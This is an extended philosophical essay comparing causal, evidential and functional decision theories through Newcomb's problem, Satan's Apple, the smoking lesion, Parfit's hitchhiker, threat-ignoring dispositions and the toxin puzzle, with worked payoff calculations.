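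Yudkowsky and Soares do offer an explanation, which is that a forecast made by modelling the agent depends on what her decision procedure yields, and a baseball score doesn't. But the explanation is incomplete, because a follower of FDT has to ask what would be different if her procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give. There is no satisfactory account of how to reason about this, which Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Until there is one, a defender of FDT could decide after the fact whether some awkward object counts as a model of the agent, which would be another way of adding clauses.

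FDT's record on known problems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares knew about many of these problems when they worked out the theory. They consider whether FDT's odder results may be a sign that it will fail some fair test nobody has thought of yet. They reply that the results look less odd once one accepts that an agent should take into account everything that depends on her decision procedure. They may be right, but only testing the theory on new problems can show whether it generalises.

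A sceptic in the thread under *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* wanted to keep the standard theory and change the problems. The sceptic proposed studying repeated games, or games with observers who might deal with the player later, instead of unrealistic one-off encounters. In those games, ordinary prudence is enough to make people keep their word. This works for the man who wants a loan, since he will need lenders again, but not for someone facing a predictor who has already filled the boxes and won't deal with them again.

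### Acting on an earlier plan

Several philosophers have proposed general rules that don't mention predictors. Under all of them, a person should carry out the plan that was best at some earlier point, even if another act looks better when the time comes. Meacham developed his version from a puzzle called Satan's Apple, which Arntzenius presented with Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he gets through all of them in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 a unit of utility to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which costs her 10 units. At each offer she can reason that taking this one piece won't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she may as well take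 it. If she reasons this way every time, she gains 1 unit from the apple and loses 10 for leaving Eden. If she instead plans to stop after a hundred pieces and keeps to the plan, she gets almost the whole apple and stays in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say that rational people who can't bind themselves to a future course of action can be exploited in some situations, so they don't blame Eve's decision theory. Meacham replies that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, with extra options. The fact that she would do well in that problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster in the original one, especially when other rules would keep her in Eden without any binding.

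Greene tests three such rules on Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the psychologist makes his forecast on Friday and offers the $1,000 bill on Monday.

#### Gauthier

David Gauthier set out his rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), mostly in connection with people who bargain with each other, and called someone who follows it a "constrained maximiser". In his version, if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later. Derek Parfit rejected this step. Greene restates the rule in terms of plans. If at some time it maximises expected utility to follow a plan that includes a certain act, the agent should perform that act when the moment arrives.

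Greene objects that the rule doesn't specify when to judge the plan. The best plan on Thursday is to refuse the bill, because the psychologist hasn't made his forecast yet, but by Saturday the best plan is to accept it. If any earlier time will do, the rule requires her both to refuse and to accept.

According to Greene, Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, under which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. This still works for assurances. A woman who has a million dollars because she planned to refuse the bill is better off refusing it than if she had never made the plan. But the rule doesn't work for threats. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to prosecute every thief and someone steals from her anyway. Prosecuting would leave her with legal fees she would have avoided without the plan, so under the weaker rule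 she lets him go. Her plan therefore doesn't deter thieves who can foresee this.

#### McClennen

Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" avoids the question of timing by actually resolving to follow a plan when she sees that it is best, and later acting on that resolution. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor at the moment she resolves. If she hears about the psychologist on Thursday, she resolves to refuse the bill. The psychologist foresees her refusal, and she refuses on Monday and ends up rich.

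But she can make a resolution only if she knows about the forecast beforehand. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about it only when she has to choose. She has made no resolution by then, so she accepts the bill just as a follower of CDT would, and the psychologist will have foreseen that too. Greene objects that a rule requiring an actual commitment will sometimes do worse than one based only on what the agent would have committed herself to.

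A resolute chooser could respond by resolving early in life to act, in any problem, as she would have resolved to act if someone had warned her about it. This resolution would cover every forecast made after she adopts it. But she would have to think of it in time, and it would make her much more like a follower of Meacham's rule. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call relying on commitments made for particular occasions "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". They say that followers of FDT simply act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act.

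#### Meacham

Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory needs no actual resolution. It uses a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available. The agent scores each strategy by the credences she started with:

value of a strategy = Σ initial credence in world w, supposing she follows the strategy × utility of w

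She then does whatever the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces. Eve has no best place to stop, since one more piece is always slightly better, but she can settle for a strategy that is good enough. The rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, and a strategy can respond to what she learns, as in the sandwich example.

Meacham leaves open whether "supposing" has the evidential theorist's sense or the causal theorist's. Greene chooses the causal sense because the evidential one goes wrong in the smoking lesion problem. The causal version faces his difficulty about time, because the agent may have no definite initial credence that the forecast is still to come.

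Greene adds that the rule can give poor results even if she has a definite credence. Suppose that, without any evidence, she thinks she is equally likely to be at any of the 20,000 days of her adult life. With a nearly perfect psychologist and a prize of $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so she accepts the bill only if he makes his forecast in her first 20 days. If the prize is $10,000, the threshold rises to 0.1, and she accepts the bill after any forecast in her first 2,000 days, more than five years. The psychologist foresees this, so she gets only $1,000, while someone whose theory led her to refuse would have got $10,000. The date and the smaller prize can change what she does, even though they don't change which theory does better.

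Meacham has a variant for people who aren't sure what their initial credences were, in which they average over the possibilities using their current credences. This helps someone who has forgotten their initial credences, but not someone who never had definite ones. Greene suggests that FDT may solve the problem, since its followers consider what their decision procedure yields and needn't ask whether the forecast comes before or after anything they do. He leaves it to further thought experiments to show whether it does.

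| Rule | Learns of the forecast on Thursday | Learns of it only on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with no means of binding herself | Accepts the bill | Accepts the bill |
| Gauthier, judging plans from before Friday | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gauthier, judging plans from after Friday | Accepts | Accepts |
| McClennen | Refuses | Accepts |
| Meacham, read causally | Depends on her initial credences | Depends on her initial credences |
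| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

### What planners lose elsewhere

People who follow these rules lose nothing in most ordinary situations. Someone who plans on Sunday to carry an umbrella if it looks like rain will still think it best to carry one when she sees the clouds on Tuesday. The best plan and the best later act differ only in special circumstances, such as when someone has responded to a prediction of the act or when a long series of small choices adds up to a disaster.

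A causal decision theorist would say that planners do lose in those circumstances, since refusing the bill on Monday costs $1,000 whatever happened on Friday. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* argues more generally that a person controls only her present choice, so what would have happened if she had chosen differently at other times is irrelevant. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. The post also describes a puzzle, because one might have expected choices at different times to fit together at least under certain restricted conditions, which Newcomb's problem appears to meet. If the argument is right, someone who refuses the bill chooses wrongly. But the argument doesn't show that planners end up poorer on average, and if they plan before the forecast they end up much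 richer.

Meacham mentions a loss that is harder to dismiss and doesn't involve a predictor. A recovering alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar, but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. Meacham's rule scores each strategy as if she will follow it. "Go to the bar and don't drink" scores better than staying at home, so under this rule she should go. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 units to her, a relapse is worth −100, and the chance of a relapse if she goes is 60 percent. Going to the bar is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56 units, while staying at home is worth 0.

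A defender can say that the rule is meant for people who will stick to it, and that someone who was sure to stay sober should go out. But people who doubt their own willpower are far more common than predictors who fill boxes. For these people, the rule has to change so that the alcoholic treats a relapse as something that may happen to her, rather than something she chooses, and decides only whether to go out.

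## Is one-boxing in Newcomb's problem a narrow win of the same kind?

Someone who one-boxes gives up $1,000, and someone who follows the cliff policy gives up far more. Both can still come out ahead if someone predicted their choice and rewarded them for it. A causal decision theorist can therefore see one-boxing as a milder version of jumping that wins only because of an odd predictor. One-boxers think their winnings are evidence that they choose well. David Lewis reported in 1981 that they had begun to taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and philosophers now name the underlying argument after that question.

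### The argument from riches

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90 percent of the time. Erica starts by pointing to what they have just won, which is $1,000,000 for her and $1,000 for Chloe. Chloe says that she was unlucky and could have won $1,001,000. So Erica works out what each of them would make on average if she faced the same choice over and over:

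one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

Erica thinks that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly. Over enough rounds, each player's average is nearly certain to come close to these figures, so Chloe's poverty was predictable. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
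2. An act is rational if and only if no alternative has a higher average return.
3. So one-boxing is rational and two-boxing isn't.

Both sides accept the first premise, because it follows from the description of the predictor. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, objects to the second. The average return in Erica's sums is just the act's expected value according to EDT, so the premise assumes what causal decision theorists deny. He thinks one-boxers should instead argue that followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, and that the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

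This version doesn't assume that EDT is right, but it can fail in two ways. If EDT's followers do badly in other problems, they may be rich because of a lucky match between the theory and the problem, as with the cliff policy. And even in Newcomb's problem, they might be rich for some reason other than good advice.

### Where evidential decision theory stops winning

EDT's best-known failure is the smoking lesion problem, with $1,000 at stake in smoking and $1,000,000 in escaping the cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 percent of people with the lesion develop the cancer, and 1 percent of people without it do. To fill in the rest, suppose that 90 percent of smokers have the lesion and 10 percent of abstainers do. A follower of EDT then calculates:

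smoking: (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

abstaining: (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) × $1,000,000 = $892,000

A follower of EDT abstains from smoking, but this doesn't protect her from the lesion. If half of EDT's followers and half of CDT's have the lesion, half of each group will escape the cancer. EDT's followers, who abstain, average $500,000, while CDT's, who smoke, average $501,000.

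But her statistics came from people who smoke because they enjoy it, and she is deciding by calculation. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with a related argument. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and someone who is deciding can notice that want, or "tickle", before she acts. Once she has taken the tickle into account, she learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette, so EDT favours smoking.

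Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a version of EDT smokes for this reason, but they point out that it also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she can observe these herself, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider it unclear whether the tickle defence works in Newcomb's problem. EDT wins both problems only if the defence works in the smoking lesion problem but fails in Newcomb's problem.

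Without the defence, EDT loses only $1,000 in the lesion problem. It gains $979,000 over CDT in Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent predictor, so its followers stay ahead on average unless they face more than 979 lesion problems for every Newcomb problem. They might well face that many, because everyday choices can have the same structure as the lesion problem. For example, people who see a doctor every week tend to be in poor health, and someone who skipped her appointments to avoid this evidence of poor health would be making the same mistake.

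The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is a stronger objection to EDT, because EDT's followers miss out on nearly all the money they win in the original. For this reason, Greene denied that their wealth in the original vindicates the theory.

Wells describes a halfway case, in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. With Gallow's 90 percent predictor, she therefore expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. If the fee is small, she still ends up much richer than a follower of CDT. But a person who looks for free and then leaves the $1,000 behind ends up richer still. Wells calls that behaviour insane and concludes that when such a predictor fills the boxes, wealth is a poor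 guide to who is choosing well.

EDT's defenders can question whether the transparent case is a fair test. Chloe, using an argument from Gibbard and Harper, reminds Erica of an earlier game with two transparent boxes, where Erica found no million and took the $1,000, while a man called Fred saw the million and left the $1,000. Fred ended up richer than Erica, yet she thinks he chose badly. Erica replies that she and Fred had different evidence, so they weren't facing the same choice and nobody should compare their winnings. Under her rule, the transparent version can't count against EDT, because people who take both boxes do better than others who see the same thing, whether or not the million is there. Greene reaches the opposite verdict because he compares theories from before the prediction, so he counts how often each theory's followers get to see the million.

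Yudkowsky and Soares support Greene's side with a story from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, and dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is safely in town, neither CDT nor EDT favours paying, so an agent who follows either theory and knows she won't pay can't honestly promise to. People who would pay lose about $11,000 on average, and people who wouldn't lose about $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem, and they wonder why some philosophers approve of one and not the other. They suggest the reason may be moral, since refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life.

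### Two attempts to turn the taunt around

Arntzenius meant his baseball bets to show that followers of EDT can end up poorer than followers of CDT. Followers of EDT back the Red Sox every time and finish $7 behind, while followers of CDT finish $7 ahead. Wells reports a 2012 reply by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, which compares bettors who have heard the same announcement. Among bettors told they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. So EDT's bet does better whichever announcement the bettor has heard. Before the announcement, the Yankees are the better bet, but EDT favours them then too.

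This reply uses Erica's rule of comparing only people with the same evidence. It also closely resembles the two-boxers' argument that two-boxing does better both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. The difference is that the bettor has heard the announcement, while the two-boxer hasn't seen inside the box. An evidential decision theorist must therefore explain why we should hold fixed what the agent knows, but not facts that are already settled and unknown to her. The reply also doesn't recover the $7, so someone judging policies by their average return over a season would still choose the one that backs the Yankees.

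Wells also thinks the baseball case fails, partly because CDT's advice in it is less stable than it looks. Suppose a follower of CDT has heard that she will lose her bet. The surer she becomes that she will back the Yankees, the surer she should be that they will lose, which makes the Red Sox look like the better bet. So if she knows herself well, she can't count on backing the Yankees every time. If bettors could pay a small fee to silence the announcer for the season, followers of CDT and EDT would both pay it and end up equally rich.

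Wells offers a case of his own, which avoids this instability. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. The player can take the box free or buy it for $3,000. Buying is plainly silly, because it gets her the same box for more money. But a predictor has forecast whether she will buy, and has set a light by these rules:

- The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor expected her to take it free.
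- The light is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The player may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. The table gives EDT's valuations when the predictor is perfect.

| What she knows | Buy for $3,000 | Take free |
|---|---|---|
| Light is on | Check is certain: +$3,000 | Check has a 2/3 chance: +$2,667 |
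| Light is off | Check has a 1/3 chance: −$3,667 | Invoice is certain: −$4,000 |
| Hasn't looked | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whatever the light shows, and she knows this beforehand. If she looks, she loses $2,000 on average. If she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box free, she loses only $1,000 on average, so she pays. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The order of preference is the same with a 99 percent predictor.

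The coin gives both players the check equally often, so neither has better opportunities. Wells considers the objection that a follower of EDT loses money only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box without paying. He answers that a follower of CDT can't bind herself either, yet doesn't lose money.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed here. They say that the two players face different problems because they have different beliefs about what they will do later.

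The players have different beliefs because they follow different theories. If that is enough to put them in different problems, we could hardly ever compare two theories over a series of choices. The reply protects EDT by limiting the argument from riches to single decisions, but a follower of EDT still makes $2,000 less per round on average.

### Were two-boxers offered less money?

Lewis and Joyce gave the now-standard reply to the taunt, which is that one-boxers are richer because the predictor put more money in front of them, and that a fair comparison would give everyone the same opportunities.

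Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, but she leaves $1,000 behind each month, while Green takes all the money he is offered. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then according to Wells, that property explains the one-boxers' riches just as eye colour explains Blue's.

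One-boxers can agree with him about Blue. She knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT favours taking both. If she started taking both tomorrow, the observer would keep leaving her the million. But if a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem started taking both, the predictor would notice at the next scan and stop leaving the million.

Gallow's Chloe answers that choosing one box today doesn't cause tomorrow's prediction, since otherwise the rounds would not be repetitions of the original choice. So the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, in which case the boxes in Erica's long run were already full before she had left any $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that she didn't cause this, but she still thinks she deserves credit for the millions, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that they are there. The two give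 up at this point, and it is hard to see what either could say next that the other would accept.

Ahmed also attacks the talk of opportunities with examples named after Harry Frankfurt. In one, a device in a voter's brain would have made him vote for the first candidate if he had been about to choose the second. He votes for the first on his own, so the device does nothing. Did he have an opportunity to vote for the second? Ahmed argues that anyone who uses Lewis and Joyce's defence has to say that certain opportunities exist in such cases. After all, two-boxers say that Erica could have had $1,001,000, even if the predictor is so good that nobody ever leaves with that sum.

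Chloe doesn't want to say that rationality has nothing to do with making money, so she looks for a fairer way to compare results. She first proposes asking what Erica's act would have earned with Chloe's boxes. By this test, the two-boxer is always $1,000 ahead. But the test fails in another game, where the predictor leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open. If it is right 80 percent of the time, people who open the black door average $20 but would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The same is true in reverse, so by this test both choices are mistakes. Comparing everyone over the same series of doors doesn't solve the problem. If the predictor foresees a player's choices, the series depends on those choices, and anyone who chose differently in that series would have to be unpredictable.

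Chloe settles on measuring the wealth that a choice creates. Each player keeps her own long run, but we subtract what the other act would have brought her there:

wealth created = Σ P(state, given the act) × (payoff of the act − payoff of the other act)

Chloe thinks one-boxers are like someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly, but who may still be richer than a good investor who started with nothing. Gallow tests the idea on another game, in which envelope Y always holds $20, while envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time.

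| Choice | Average winnings | What the other act would have brought | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

By this measure one-boxing isn't a win, and neither is jumping to please a forecaster who has already either cured the child or declined to. Each act makes things worse than they would otherwise have been, even if the people who do it are rich or fortunate. A causal decision theorist who accepts this measure doesn't need to know how common predictors are to conclude this.

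In the envelope game, the measure favors X, which wastes $10, over Y, which wastes $70, yet people who take X go home with half as much money as people who take Y. Chloe accepts this and says that people can end up poor because they are rational. But her original excuse, that one-boxers are richer than two-boxers because they collect money the predictor left for them, doesn't fit this game. People who take Y usually have an extra $100 in front of them too, but they never touch it. They are richer because they take a sure $20 that was available to everyone, including Chloe.

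### A seller who profits from causal decision theory

Two-boxers never leave Newcomb's problem with less money than they brought, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the same reasoning can lose them money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to choose. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

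Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or nothing.

1. Box 1 holds money unless the seller expected him to buy it, so the probability of money there is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁.
2. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums come to 1 + p₀ in total. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more.
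3. By CDT, buying that box is worth at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys.
4. The seller will have foreseen his choice 75 percent of the time, so the box he buys holds money only 25 percent of the time. On average he makes 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT and the other theories that one-box favour buying nothing. The buyer could have kept his dollar, so his loss doesn't depend on anyone else being luckier or better treated.

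In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He is now certain to lose $0.20, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

These cases also bear on how narrow CDT's losses are. Some causal decision theorists have dismissed Newcomb's problem because nobody expects to face it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people have a reason to set up schemes that take money from others. How common predictors are then depends partly on how many people are worth exploiting.

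Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal decision theorist might make. He could deny that anyone can predict him well enough. But even if the seller is right only 51 percent of the time about which box he will take, she can put $2.02 in the other one, and he will still buy and still lose on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors. Over about 2.2 million rounds, one online program had won 61 percent more rounds than it had lost.

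The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, which would beat the original scheme. But orthodox CDT never requires him to, since it rates the coin no higher than the box he likes best. The seller can also adapt by emptying both boxes if she sees that he is going to toss a coin.

Another reply is that CDT's advice often changes over time and nobody objects. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT favours committing to one box before the forecast and taking both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the forecast justifies that change. Between Monday and Tuesday, nothing happens except that the choice is no longer in the future.

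The most promising reply changes the theory a little. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities instead of one set, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the probabilities that are worst for it, he buys nothing. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better whatever the probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they also say a modified theory could avoid it and still recommend two-boxing.

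### One-boxing for a different reason

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT wins where CDT and EDT each lose. In the table, the predictor and the driver are right 99 percent of the time, half of all people have the lesion, and EDT doesn't use the tickle defence.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
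| Transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | about $990,000 |
| Driver in the desert | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | about −$11,000 |
| Seller with two boxes | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 |

FDT also does well in Wells's game, at least the version of FDT that chooses whole policies. Paying $3,000 for a box that is available for free isn't worthwhile under any policy for responding to the light, so FDT's followers take the box for free and gain $1,000.

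Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke. In both problems, something she can't affect determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and then she chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal decision theorist would accept an offer, made before the prediction, that bound her to take one box, but would refuse an offer, made before the cancer spreads, that bound her not to smoke. By her own theory, then, the problems must differ in some way that matters. A causal decision theorist can agree and say that the difference disappears once the predictor has made its prediction.

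If FDT's record holds up, one-boxing differs from jumping off every cliff, because the same rule that leads a follower of FDT to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem also leads her to accept $1,000 from a bank. The record still has the gaps described earlier, including the two-door machine and the lack of a settled account of what depends on a decision procedure.

Isaacs and Levinstein use the same contrast to argue that EDT one-boxes for a bad reason. Lewis had said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it favours acts that bring good news even when they don't make anything better. Isaacs and Levinstein think that Newcomb's problem can't prove him right, since FDT also one-boxes without treating acts as news, so they offer a case in which only EDT goes wrong.

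John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes once per round. Green indicates heads and red indicates tails, and the light is 90 percent reliable. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it flashes red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he doesn't know which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

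Suppose 200 prisoners are in John's position, with tails for 100 of them. If none of them ever pays, the prisoners who will be tortured see 180 red flashes on average and the others see 20, so a red flash means a 90 percent chance of torture. If they all pay, rigged lights add flashes, the figures become 189 and 29, and the chance falls to about 86.7 percent. Paying would therefore be slightly good news for John, so under EDT he should pay if he dreads torture much more than losing a dollar or two.

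The captors torture 100 prisoners in either case. Those who pay are poorer and no safer, so the taunt now works against EDT. How John should reason about which round he is in is disputed, but Isaacs and Levinstein show that the result holds on all the main views if the two flashes always differ in brightness. The tickle defence doesn't help, because it matters whether John actually pays, not what urge he notices beforehand. Unlike the person who refuses to look in the box, John isn't paying to stop himself from making a bad choice later.

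The EDT follower's loss in the cell is tiny next to the $979,000 that EDT gains from a good predictor, and it would barely change a sum of average returns. It matters because it separates two reasons for one-boxing that give the same answer in Newcomb's problem. A follower of FDT takes one box but keeps her dollar in the cell, because the predictor's forecast depends on her decision procedure and the captors' coin doesn't.

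## If a policy pays on average, is every act it requires rational?

Unlike the cliff policy, which wins in one scenario but loses on average, some policies do well on average but require a disastrous act in a rare, unlucky case. Anyone who defends FDT by its average return has to explain what a follower should do in that case, because in some problems FDT's followers knowingly choose ruin or death.

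### The man who ignored threats

In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell adapted an example from Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe shines them. Afterwards, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, even when ignoring them harms him, and everyone can see this too. Tom notices and leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off.

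To see how good the pill was, suppose that giving in costs Joe $10 in time and polish, and that dying costs him the equivalent of $10,000,000. Without the pill, Tom would threaten Joe every day, but with it he threatens Joe only by mistake, with probability s each day.

cost of giving in = $10 a day

cost of ignoring threats = s × $10,000,000 a day

Ignoring threats is better as long as s is below one in a million. If Tom slips one day in ten million, ignoring threats costs Joe an average of $1 a day. Over fifty years, giving in would cost him about $182,500, while ignoring threats would cost him an average of about $18,250, which is the dollar value of his 1 in 550 chance of dying.

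Once Tom slips and makes the threat, those odds no longer affect the outcome of Joe's choice. Tom will carry out the threat, so giving in costs $10 and ignoring him costs $10,000,000. Even if Joe's giving in led Tom to resume his daily threats for fifty years, Joe would lose far less by giving in. Chappell considers Joe's decision to ignore the threat as foolish as Tom's slip. He concludes that a disposition can be worth having without being worth acting on.

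Joe would do better still if he ignored deliberate threats and gave in to mistaken ones, but he would need some way to tell them apart. If they look the same to him, then giving in to Tom's mistaken threats means giving in to his deliberate ones too, and Tom can see this and will threaten him daily. To prevent that, Joe has to accept the risk of ignoring a mistaken threat.

### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

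Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on any disposition it was rational to adopt, which implies that Joe dies rationally. He thought that people could choose how they make decisions, and could do so well or badly. In his view, if people who keep to a certain way of deciding do better than people who weigh each act afresh, then that way of deciding is rational, and so are the acts that follow from it.

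Parfit attacked the principle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He then raves that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. The robber can see that threats won't work on him now. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

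A supporter of Gauthier can answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating at all, so he is no counterexample to a principle about ways of deliberating. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments of this narrower kind. They separate evaluating acts from evaluating deliberative procedures, then defend following a beneficial procedure even when it leads someone to choose against her preferences.

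Joe's case gets around this answer, because Joe can be perfectly lucid when he ignores the threat. The argument against Gauthier is then:

1. It was rational for Joe to become someone who ignores threats.
2. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational for Joe to ignore Tom's threat, although this kills him and gains him nothing.
4. It can't be rational to do that, so Gauthier's principle is false.

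A supporter of Gauthier can accept the third step and reject the fourth. Joe's readiness to die kept Tom away for years, and that protection came with the risk of a day like this. That is true, but Joe has already had those years and won't lose them by giving in. The two sides disagree about whether a benefit he has already received gives him a reason to act now, so the argument will persuade only people who already find the third step absurd.

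Under Gauthier's later, weaker rule, a person carries out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. So Joe should give in, because without the pill he would be shining shoes, which is better than being dead. But Tom can foresee this, as the shopkeeper's thieves could, so he has no reason to leave Joe alone. The weaker rule saves Joe's life on the day of the slip but costs him $10 on every other day. With the figures above, he does worse on average than someone who would ignore the threat.

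### Is it enough to be believed irrational?

The commenter on Chappell's post who thought that people in such stories only want to seem irrational drew on game theory. If Tom believes that Joe will ignore threats, Tom's best response is to leave Joe alone. As long as Tom does so, Joe loses nothing by being ready to ignore threats. Each is then doing the best he can given what the other is doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The commenter concluded that supposedly irrational behaviour stops being irrational once the other player expects it.

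This explains the many days when Tom doesn't slip. But a Nash equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the other's, so Joe's response to a threat doesn't have to be his best one if Tom's strategy never calls for making that threat. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to be best replies from every point in the game, including points the players don't expect to reach. Joe's strategy fails this standard because, once Tom has made the threat, ignoring it costs Joe $9,999,990 more than giving in. If we assume that Tom carries out his threats, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which he threatens Joe and Joe gives in.

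So game theory contains both sides of the dispute. The commenter's point would help Joe more if Joe could bluff, since he could then deter Tom and still give in after a slip. In Chappell's story, Joe can't bluff because Tom would know he was bluffing.

### When following through costs little

Joe's case is extreme because keeping to the policy kills him. Keeping to the plan does much less harm in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and if she has it, she gets the money in the morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

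By the afternoon, she will have no reason to drink. She can foresee this tonight, and Kavka argued that people can't intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do, so she can't get the million. Joe could take a pill to make himself ignore threats, but the woman can only deliberate. If she clearly believes that drinking would be irrational, she can't form the intention, however useful it would be. Gauthier's weaker rule does better here than it did for Joe. Under this rule she should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, and knowing that she should drink lets her intend to.

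Parfit's hitchhiker, who needs the driver in the desert to expect her to pay $1,000, has much the same problem. With the stakes given earlier, paying is the better policy even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, judging 50.03 percent of those who will pay and 50.03 percent of those who won't correctly.

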